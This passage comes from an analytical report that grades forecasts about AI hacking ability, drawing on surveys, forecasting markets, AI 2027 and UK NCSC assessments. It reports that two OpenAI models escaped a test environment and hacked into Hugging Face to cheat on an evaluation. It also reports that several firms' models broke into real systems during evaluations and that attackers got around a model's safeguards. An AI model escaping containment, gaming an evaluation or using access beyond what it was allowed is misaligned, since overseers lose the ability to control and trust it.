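| WithSecure and Traficom, 2022: AI plans and carries out campaigns autonomously | Likely by December 2027 | A real target | Right by a generous standard, open by a strict one |

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has more official standing than any of these. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK, and a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes it. Its statements about cyber attacks are mostly assessments of what AI could do at the time of writing, so we can check their accuracy but can't score them as forecasts.

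The International AI Safety Report's assessments of AI's current hacking ability were mostly accurate. The interim edition of May 2024 found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks, which matches AISI's results from early 2024, when models failed most apprentice-level tasks. The January 2025 edition reported that AI had shown ability in tasks of low and medium complexity. The February 2026 edition noted that AI was automating more parts of an attack, but that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

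These assessments went out of date quickly. Two months after the February 2026 edition, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, and by December two models had solved Zero Energy. The experts' statement about real attacks still holds by a strict standard, but a government that used the February edition to plan for the rest of the year would have been badly prepared. The experts were careful not to claim more than the evidence supported, which is sensible when describing the present but gives readers little help with a capability that changes within months.

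### Who gains more, and who forecast better

Some experts predicted the balance between attackers and defenders instead of a date. In 2025, Guo and colleagues, who are academic computer scientists, reviewed research and real-world reports on each stage of an attack. They rated AI's effect on a four-step scale, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use in the real world. They found that AI was already helping attackers deceive people on a large scale. Using AI to exploit software flaws was still mainly a research topic, and AI had attempted whole attacks only in early experiments.

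They argued that AI would probably benefit attackers more in the short term, but that a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. They were pessimistic partly because defenders had not widely adopted AI for sorting and repairing flaws. A later version of the paper, with Potter as first author, adds a survey of experts, who also expected attackers to keep their advantage but thought it would gradually narrow.

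This forecast is too vague to grade. There is no agreed measure of the advantage, and "gradually" could mean two years or twenty. The evidence so far is also mixed. OpenAI's programme uses AI to fix flaws, the task at which Guo and colleagues found defenders weakest. But Axios reports that AI agents are sending large numbers of unwanted submissions to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. If the volunteers can't keep up, finding more flaws may help defenders less than hoped.

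Only one comparison between forecasts by AI specialists and security specialists is reasonable, and the security specialists were closer to the truth. In a December 2022 report, Finnish security specialists thought it likely that AI would find vulnerabilities and run attack campaigns by itself within five years. In October 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of about ten years for AI to find and patch a single flaw, which is an easier task.

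I would not put much weight on this comparison, though, if it were used to decide whom to ask next time.

The Finnish report reflects the views of a few authors, and WithSecure sells protection against the attacks the report describes. Buchanan and colleagues also knew security well and were much more cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI forecasting in general lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge forecasters' accuracy. Three rounds of Grace's surveys over seven years produced just one resolved forecast about hacking.

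## How did forecasting platforms and forecasting surveys do?

The best-scored forecasts about AI and hacking come from 421 volunteers who answered an online survey around the start of 2025. They expected AI to get much better at tasks from hacking contests within the year, and the actual improvement was 1.7 times as large as expected. Two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, have also hosted questions on the subject. Metaculus combines probabilities that people submit. On Manifold, people bet on outcomes, mostly with play money, and the price serves as a probability. Most of the platforms' questions were about damage, and very few people answered the ones about AI's ability to hack.

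### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions, which were open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025.

Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample of AI researchers or security experts. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, found that 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents as a whole were probably more likely than any other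 group to expect too much of AI.

In one question, respondents forecast the best score an AI would reach by the end of 2025 on *Cybench*, the benchmark of 40 professional-level contest tasks. The AI could have up to ten attempts at each task, because human teams in these competitions can usually submit more than one answer, but running it could not cost more than paying people to do the same work. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%, so the score rose by 47 percentage points rather than the expected 27.

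The survey covered four other benchmarks, and forecasters did better on all of them:

| Benchmark | Score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain divided by expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cybench* (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
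| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported FrontierMath score of about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward, so the errors largely cancelled out. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its final score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. Still, forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to everyday programming, so the survey doesn't show a general tendency to underestimate.

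### Why the hacking forecast was too low

A few dozen respondents explained their *Cybench* forecasts, and Epoch AI used their explanations to identify two likely reasons for the error. Some respondents remarked that the tasks looked hard but didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since evidence that a model was good at hacking would bring more scrutiny.

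People who gave the second reason were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what AI would be able to do. For example, someone might have expected AI to be able to solve 80% of the tasks but forecast a best published score of 60%. The median may therefore understate how capable respondents thought AI would become. The companies did publish their scores.

The information in the survey was also out of date. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 45% when the US government's AI Safety Institute tested it. If respondents had added the same 27 points to that score, they would have forecast 72%, so the outdated figure could explain up to half of the 20-point error. This mistake takes little effort to avoid, but it is easy to make when few organisations run a test and some publish their results in long technical documents.

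The *Cybench* error looks more avoidable given how respondents reasoned about SWE-bench Verified. Several argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep middle of an S-shaped curve. This led them to forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, but it would have helped on *Cybench*, because a score of 35% or 45% is close to the steepest part of the curve.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On *Cybench*, 70% of the 130 usable ranges contained the result. That does not prove overconfidence, because everyone was forecasting the same event, and one unexpected result can fall outside many ranges. Across all seven numerical questions, the average share was 77%, close to the intended 80%. Only the question about AI companies' revenue had a lower share than *Cybench*, at 58%.

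No group of forecasters clearly understood hacking especially well. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks overall as people who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the organization's staff did particularly well on *Cybench*, and one of them, Jonas Vollmer, finished 10th of 413 overall. But Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where his forecast was too high, and two of his colleagues' forecasts for RE-Bench were also too high. People who expect fast progress everywhere will do well on whichever benchmark's scores rise fastest, so the staff's success on *Cybench* is only weak evidence that they understood hacking.

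### The questions about OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also included questions about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' dangerous capabilities by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three questions resolved yes. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their mean is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

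That comparison depends on one disputed resolution. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues then expected the chemical and biological question to resolve as ambiguous. The organisers resolved it yes because later models appeared to meet the original definition. Without that question, the mean falls to 0.14, which is clearly better than guessing. A fourth question, on persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI stopped tracking that risk.

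Respondents correctly judged the cybersecurity event more likely than not, but they gave it only a 60% chance, and it happened within about the first third of the year. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that gathers information online, reached the medium level before the rating system changed in April. One weakness of the question as a measure of hacking ability is that the answer depended on a judgement by the company that made the model.

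### Copies on Metaculus and Manifold

AI Digest's questions also appeared on the platforms, but few people answered them. On Metaculus, nine people answered *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* and eight answered *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, the copy of the cybersecurity rating question. The latest estimate for the Cybench question was 82.6%, almost exactly right, but people could keep updating it as new scores came out, so it can't be compared with a forecast from January.

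Manifold's market on the best *Cybench* score allows a fairer comparison. Its real-prize version closed on 13 February 2025, a few weeks after the survey. Seven traders had spread their money over six ranges of scores:

| Score at the end of 2025 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 47.5% or less | 12% |
| 50–60% | 9% |
| 62.5–72.5% | 17% |
| 75–85% (the result) | 20% |
| 87.5–97.5% | 23% |
| 100% | 19% |

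The median falls in the correct range largely because of how the ranges were drawn, so the traders' advantage over the survey's 62% is smaller than it looks. The traders gave every range a nearly equal chance, and an equal split would also have put the median on the edge of the correct range. Their squared errors over all six ranges add up to 0.78, slightly better than the 0.83 for an equal split.

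Even a well-defined benchmark can produce an ambiguous score. One trader commented on the market that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have solved 30 tasks, but that its testers had run only 37 of the 40 because of technical problems. Its score would be 81% of the tasks it attempted or 75% of the full benchmark.

### Questions about attacks and damage

Most of the other questions on the platforms date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT made language models famous. They are of little use for assessing what forecasters thought between 2018 and 2022.

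The most popular question was Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), where LLM means large language model. Two of the site's users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked about a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*. They also posed a similar question about stolen intellectual property. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) was about an AI breaking in without human guidance. None of these events happened by the deadline.

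| Event | Forecasters | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack using a language model, before 30 September 2024 | 32 | 35% | 0.12 |
| The same, before 2025 | 132 | 0.4% at the close | 0.00 |
| Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, before 2025 | 84 | 0.5% | 0.00 |
| Theft of over $10 million of intellectual property, before 2025 | 63 | 5% | 0.00 |
| AI breaks into another computer system by itself, before 2025 | 29 | 5% | 0.00 |

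Forecasters earned these very good scores mostly by predicting that nothing dramatic would happen soon. The question about an independent break-in opened on 9 December 2024 and closed the next day, with three weeks left in the year. The 0.4% also overstates forecasters' skill, because it is the final figure on a question that had been open for 15 months.

Metaculus also gives a "baseline score", which we can use to estimate roughly what forecasters thought earlier. If they give probability p to the outcome that occurs, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), averaged over the life of the question. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The community scored 16.2, about the same as a constant 44% forecast that the attack would happen. That fits the 35% in the table and the 30% that traders gave on Manifold in September 2024. Forecasters therefore greatly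 overestimated the chance of a major AI-assisted attack for much of the period, while the later *Cybench* forecasts were too low.

The only dated forecast of a break-in by AI did badly. The Metaculus question *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) opened in May 2025. Its 14 forecasters gave a median date of July 2028 and a 25% chance that it would happen by the end of January 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment without internet access and hacked into Hugging Face. The models did this to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). The break-in appears to meet the question's criteria, two years before the median date.

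Forecasters looked much more accurate on questions with distant deadlines. In October 2024 the Metaculus community gave a 95% chance that an AI would independently break into another system before 2033. Manifold's version of the question, with 40 traders, stood at 88% in April 2025. If the Hugging Face case counts, those forecasts score about 0.00 and 0.01. Forecasters correctly expected such an incident but thought it would come later than it did, an error that only a question about the date could reveal.

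### Why so few questions give a clear answer

Many platform questions rely on words such as "major", "important" or "widely attributed", which can make them hard to score. In January 2025, three forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) gave such an attack a 19% chance. AI clearly played an important part in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported that November, but the attackers broke into only a few of their targets, so it is debatable whether the attack was large-scale. The forecast's Brier score is 0.66 if the attack counts and 0.04 if it doesn't.

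Some question writers tried to be more precise. One Manifold market defined "relying heavily" on a language model as the model doing the majority of the technical work. That helps, but outsiders rarely know who or what did the work in a real attack. In a question about attacks on infrastructure, the RAND Forecasting Initiative listed the sectors that counted and gave measurable signs of disruption, such as a service outage of at least two hours. These criteria make harm easier to judge, but AI's part in it is still hard to establish.

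Forecasting questions about AI in general often resolve slowly or unclearly. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) could use only the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, partly because some questions ran for more than six years.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini has tried to get individuals to make forecasts they can't later reinterpret. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) introduced a questionnaire with about 30 questions. Half ask for a probability, and half ask for a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini emails participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them what they predicted. The essay reports no results, so it adds no hacking forecast to score. The yearly reminders would be useful in security, where people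 easily forget how impossible something seemed a few years earlier.

### The hacking forecasts in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progresses from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. A supplement, Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, gave numbers for the hacking ability of the leading company's best internal model:

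| Date | *Cybench* score | Hacking horizon | Top hackers the AI could replace on one-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | fewer than 1 |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1 |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 3 |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 250 |

The *Cybench* forecast was excellent. According to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (May 2026), the best public score at the end of 2025 was 82%, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task on its first attempt in 2026, at least seven months before Dean's date for 100%. Progress may have been somewhat faster than Dean thought even in 2025, since he was forecasting internal models, which he expected to be ahead of public ones. He had an advantage over the survey's respondents because they had answered about two and a half to four months earlier, but he had also fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores,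 which many of them had not.

The horizon forecast is harder to grade. It is a 50% time horizon, measured by how long a top team of five would need. To estimate it, he assumed that solving all *Cybench* tasks of a given length meant solving half of real hacking tasks of that length, because contest tasks are unusually well specified. He then divided the task length by five, because a contestant knows that a solution exists, while a real attacker might have to try about five approaches to find one that works. The longest *Cybench* task took the first human team to solve it about 25 hours, so a perfect score corresponds to a horizon of about 5 hours.

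Nobody has timed teams of five on a representative set of hacking tasks, but AISI's practice network The Last Ones allows a rough check. It would take one person an estimated 20 hours, or five people four hours if they could divide the work perfectly. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. This suggests that the forecast for December 2026 was about right or slightly too cautious, although one undefended network is a poor substitute for hacking tasks in general.

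The last column overestimated AI's hacking ability, at least for 2025. It implies that by December 2025 an AI could do 95% of the tasks that take a top hacker one day, at least as cheaply or as fast as the hacker. According to AISI, models at that time completed apprentice-level tasks only about half the time.

The likely cause is a mistake in how Dean converted the time horizon into a number of hackers. He multiplied the horizon by five people and divided by an eight-hour day, so 5 hours became about three hackers. But the horizon is for 50% success and the number of hackers is for 95%, and he didn't adjust for the difference. On METR's time-horizon curve, with β = 1, the 95% horizon is one-nineteenth of the 50% horizon, so the 25 person-hours would shrink to about 80 minutes, much less than one hacker's working day.

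Dean also polled security professionals at two workshops, but we can't infer from their answers when they expected AI to match them. In November 2024, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would most likely steal an advanced AI model from a US company before 2030. That forecast is about what states will do, and it remains open. In January 2025, ten participants estimated that an AI would need to handle hacking tasks that take a top team about 271 days before it could take control of its own server in a well-protected data centre. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment with far less ability than that, but the environment may have been much less secure than the data centre in the question.

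The scenario itself predicted more loosely that the leading AI of late 2025 would be "a good hacker". AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged that AI was by then very strong at helping human hackers but that its ability to work alone was unclear. Evidence about its ability to work alone came a few months later. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not found entirely new classes of flaw. Mozilla had early access through Anthropic, but its own browser was at risk, so it had good reason to assess the model carefully.

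Hacking was one of the areas in which *AI 2027* held up best. AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. AI Futures Project was grading its own work, but the overall result is unflattering and the benchmark scores are public.

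### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts are for the end of 2026, so they had not been finally scored on 5 December. A model has now solved all of *Cybench*, so that benchmark can no longer be used to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

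Two Manifold markets about hacking also run to the end of December. One, *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability*, had 17 traders and stood at 90% in April 2026. It resolves yes only if an entry in the standard public catalogue of software flaws credits an AI agent with finding the flaw by itself. AI agents had already found flaws in widely used software, so much of the remaining 10% was probably doubt about how the catalogue would word the credit. The market's creator had put the chance at only about 55%.

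Manifold's *Stephen Casper* market also stood at 90%. It is on that AI researcher's prediction that a system with hacking abilities comparable to Mythos will be widely available by the end of the year. GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, and the Astra models have since solved a much harder network. But AISI switched off the Astra models' safeguards for that test, so the market's outcome may depend on whether an ability counts as available when safeguards block it in the public version.

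## How did government threat assessments do?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the easiest government body to grade, because its analysts use probability terms with defined meanings. Its forecasts of January 2024 and May 2025 were mostly right about how attackers would use AI, but too cautious about what AI would soon be able to do. In June 2026 it joined its American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts in issuing a much more urgent warning that gave no probabilities.

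### January 2024: a forecast for each stage of an attack

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, the NCSC looked two years ahead and judged that "more advanced uses" of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". It did not define "more advanced uses", but gave the generation of advanced malware as an example. Only eleven months remained before 2025, and no attacker is publicly known to have achieved such uses in that time, so "unlikely" scores 0.09.

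A table in the assessment is more informative because it shows how much the NCSC expected AI to help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. The NCSC's scale has four levels, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. In the version below, "clear" stands for plain "uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers and criminals |
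|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Clear |
| Tricking people and getting passwords | Clear | Clear | Significant, from a low base |
| Tools (malware and exploits) | Some, as a realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Movement through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Clear | Clear | Clear |

The forecast for social engineering was right. The NCSC expected AI to remove the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing, and thought unskilled attackers would gain most. Guo and colleagues found that by 2025 AI was already helping attackers deceive people on a large scale.

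The "moderate" rating for reconnaissance was probably too low for capable states. Anthropic estimated that Claude did most of the work in the state-sponsored espionage campaign of September 2025, and it could hardly have done so without doing much of the reconnaissance. But one campaign doesn't show how much AI helped states in general.

The NCSC expected exploit development to keep relying on human expertise in the near term, and this was correct for the two years the forecast covered. AI became good at exploiting unknown flaws only with Mythos Preview in April 2026, about three months after that period ended.

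The forecast for less-skilled attackers is harder to grade because the assessment is inconsistent. In the table, they get moderate uplift in tools, but according to the text, it is "highly likely" that any limited uplift will be restricted to attackers who are already capable. If a novice used a chatbot to write working malware, that would support the table and contradict the text.

The NCSC was most clearly wrong about movement through the network. It expected AI to give even the most capable states minimal uplift at this stage, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 campaign. Within three months of the end of the forecast period, Mythos Preview also completed The Last Ones, AISI's practice network, which mainly tests this stage because the attacker starts inside.

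The last row is the NCSC's prediction that AI would help attackers summarise stolen data and pick out what was valuable. Outsiders can't really check this, because attackers do that work on their own computers, where victims and investigators rarely see it.

### Why the 2024 forecast was too cautious about capability

The NCSC thought AI could produce malware that evaded security filters only if it was trained on high-quality exploit data. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough malware to train such a model. It expected sophisticated uses of AI to stay with attackers who had high-quality training data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking.

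The NCSC was right that a state-sponsored group would be among the first to make advanced use of AI, but wrong about the main obstacle. Its assessment was reasonable for an attacker who builds a specialised hacking model and needs a collection of malware to train it on. The group behind the 2025 campaign instead used a commercial model that Anthropic had already trained for general work. The group still needed skill to direct the model and get around its safeguards.

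The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility", meaning somewhat less than an even chance, that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread. In May 2025 it still thought that only highly capable states with good training data could use AI to its full potential in the near term, but was almost certain that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

The 2024 assessment also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. The NCSC warned that a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and zero-days, and recommended keeping the assumption under review. The glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as one that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Under this definition, the forecast's defenders can't excuse a wrong prediction by calling any surprising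 advance a breakthrough. AI had not clearly met the definition by January 2026, so the assumption held and it is fair to grade the forecast.

### May 2025: would attacks still need people?

The NCSC made its most important forecast about capability in its next assessment, on 7 May 2025, when it judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". According to Tech Monitor, the minister Pat McFadden presented the assessment as declassified intelligence. Secret information about foreign hackers is useful for judging their intentions, but it probably did little to help the NCSC predict how good the next commercial models would be.

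The score depends on what counts as such an attack. The scores below use 30%, the midpoint of "unlikely".

| Reading | Evidence by 5 December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: attackers use AI to carry out a whole advanced attack on a real target without human help | No public case | 0.09 if this is still true at the deadline |
| Intermediate: AI breaks into a real system by itself, by any method | Several cases in mid-2026 | 0.49 |
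| Loose: AI carries out an advanced attack by itself in a test | Two models solve Zero Energy | 0.49 |

The strict reading seems closest to what the NCSC meant. Its assessment was about the use of AI in intrusions, and in the next sentence the NCSC wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". The 2025 espionage campaign fits this description well, since people still made the important decisions.

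The forecast failed on the intermediate reading. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most of the models used basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, so it would be a stretch to call most of these incidents advanced attacks. They were also not operations by criminals or spies.

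The loose reading depends on the word "development", since someone can develop an attack without using it on a victim. AISI concluded that the models in its Zero Energy test could compromise a more secure network without human help. A critic could still object that the test was not end-to-end, because the models started with a connection to the network and benefited from a configuration mistake.

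Giving the strict and loose readings equal weight produces a Brier score of 0.29, a little worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. That is mediocre, but an event with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. The unqualified sentence about skilled attackers was more misleading. A hospital or bank that relied on the claim that they "will need to remain in the loop" would have had no reason to prepare for the 30% chance that they would not.

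The outcome also depends on what "to 2027" means. If it means the start of that year, the strict forecast has less than four weeks left and will probably prove correct. If it includes all of 2027, the forecast has almost thirteen months left, and the best models are improving quickly.

The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely", but it didn't define a surprise, so the warning can't be scored properly. It was still good advice, because AISI, another part of the same government, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did.

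### Where the NCSC was right

The NCSC did better on several other questions in the same two assessments:

| Forecast | Probability word | Result by 5 December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | Probably right, but nobody has measured AI's share | 0.00 if right, 0.95 if wrong |
| 2025: the most significant development comes from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development | Highly likely | Right | 0.02 |
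| 2025: most groups other than highly capable states use or adapt commercial and open-source models | Almost certain | Right, as far as public cases show | 0.00 |
| 2025: everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Has not happened | 0.00 |

The May 2025 forecast about vulnerability research deserves the most credit, because many people then still associated AI-assisted hacking mainly with phishing. The NCSC itself had put social engineering first only 16 months earlier. By autumn 2026 software makers were repairing flaws at record rates. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed the faster finding and fixing of flaws to AI. A British government pilot that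 used AI to search government networks for weaknesses found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical.

So far, the evidence that AI helps find vulnerabilities is stronger than the evidence that it increases damage from attacks. The NCSC had expected AI to help attackers get into systems, but the first large effect visible to outsiders was a surge in software fixes. According to Martin, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation as of 3 November 2026.

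Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software frameworks that let AI agents run hacking tools. Developers had built these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation pays people to attack its own systems. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

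The NCSC had forecast something close to this in May 2025. It expected criminals to focus on getting around the safeguards on available models and commercial security-testing tools. It also expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack, and in November 2026 it found that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses.

One related forecast was only half right. The NCSC thought it highly likely that by 2027 skilled attackers would be using AI-enabled automation for both scale and evasion. The frameworks of late 2026 work quickly and cheaply at scale, but they are easy to detect. They may seem so partly because quieter AI-assisted intrusions are less likely to appear in the NCSC's reports.

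The 2024 forecast about attack volume is hard to count as correct. The NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but the marked rise began in September 2026, about eight months after the two-year forecast period ended. If AI had little effect on volume before then, the NCSC predicted harm too early and capability too late.

In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). These counts don't settle how well the assessments did, because they depend on which victims report an attack and don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and known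 flaws.

In 2024 the NCSC proposed treating a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as the sign that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. This was a poor indicator, because the espionage campaign of September 2025 came a year before the marked rise. Anyone waiting for the total number of attacks to jump would have missed the campaign.

### Revisions in 2026

The British government changed its tone in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats, and the NCSC published a post on why defenders needed to prepare for the most advanced models. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* gives the main evidence, which is an AISI finding that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months instead of every eight.

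That change makes a large difference to a forecast. In the 20 months from May 2025 to January 2027, something that doubles every eight months grows almost sixfold, while something that doubles every four months grows 32-fold. An analyst who understood the state of AI in May 2025 could still have predicted far too little progress by the end of 2026.

The government's practical advice hardly changed. It recommended the same precautions against AI-enabled attacks as against ordinary ones, including its Cyber Essentials certification scheme. That was sensible if AI mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, and by November the NCSC thought good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

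On 22 June 2026, the heads of six agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

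The Five Eyes forecast can't be given a Brier score because it contains no probability, test or deadline, and "months" could mean eleven or thirty. News outlets also turned it into different forecasts. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) put the attacks themselves in the future, though Anthropic had reported an AI-run espionage campaign seven months earlier. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* described models that would soon surpass prevailing security knowledge. The agencies had written that AI was "already here" and was lowering barriers for attackers.

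Events since June fit the warning quite well. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy became public just over five months later, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September. But the agencies issued their warning after Mythos Preview had shown what was coming. They deserve credit for recognising how fast AI was improving, but less credit for foresight than if they had given the same warning in 2024.

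### New forecasts for 2028

The NCSC has since made several longer-term forecasts, including in a new formal assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028. The new forecasts are more alarming than the old ones, but not all are easier to grade.

One forecast concerns known flaws in the ageing technology that runs critical infrastructure. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that in June 2026 the NCSC thought attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit such flaws at scale by 2028. *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the government called such attacks "highly likely" in a parliamentary answer on 8 July. The NCSC may have raised its estimate, or someone may have left out the word "highly" in June. If the attacks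 don't happen, "likely" will score 0.42 and "highly likely" 0.72.

The annual review of November 2026 added a separate forecast that a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware was highly likely by 2028. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.) Such an attack would probably be public, which makes the forecast easier to grade. But "AI-powered" could mean that AI wrote the malware or that the malware consults a model while it runs, and investigators may be unable to establish either. Mercer also gives the deadline as "before 2028", which is a year earlier than some readers might take "by 2028" to mean.

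The review's forecast about foreign governments is even vaguer. The NCSC thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028. Nobody has agreed how many operations would make that use routine, and those states will not publish a count.

The NCSC has also made two different claims about who benefits from AI. In September its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, argued that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences were not mature enough to rely on. The annual review said defenders would keep a structural advantage because they control their own networks and can change them. Both could be true over different periods, but neither claim includes a date when the advantage should switch.

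On 1 December the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC was careful not to present the results as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) quotes the NCSC's view that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK business networks. "Possible – perhaps likely" spans more than one official probability band, and "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%.

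The post also warned organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. That includes the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025. The post came 19 months after that assessment was published and, on one reading, more than a year before its deadline.

The most useful forecast in the post is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability in 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the best models by four to six months. That lag would put the date in the first half of the year, so the forecast allows for some delay. The obvious test is whether an open-weight model can solve Zero Energy by the end of 2027. If "likely" again means about 65%, the forecast will score 0.12 if one can and 0.42 if none can.

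## How did AI companies' own statements do?

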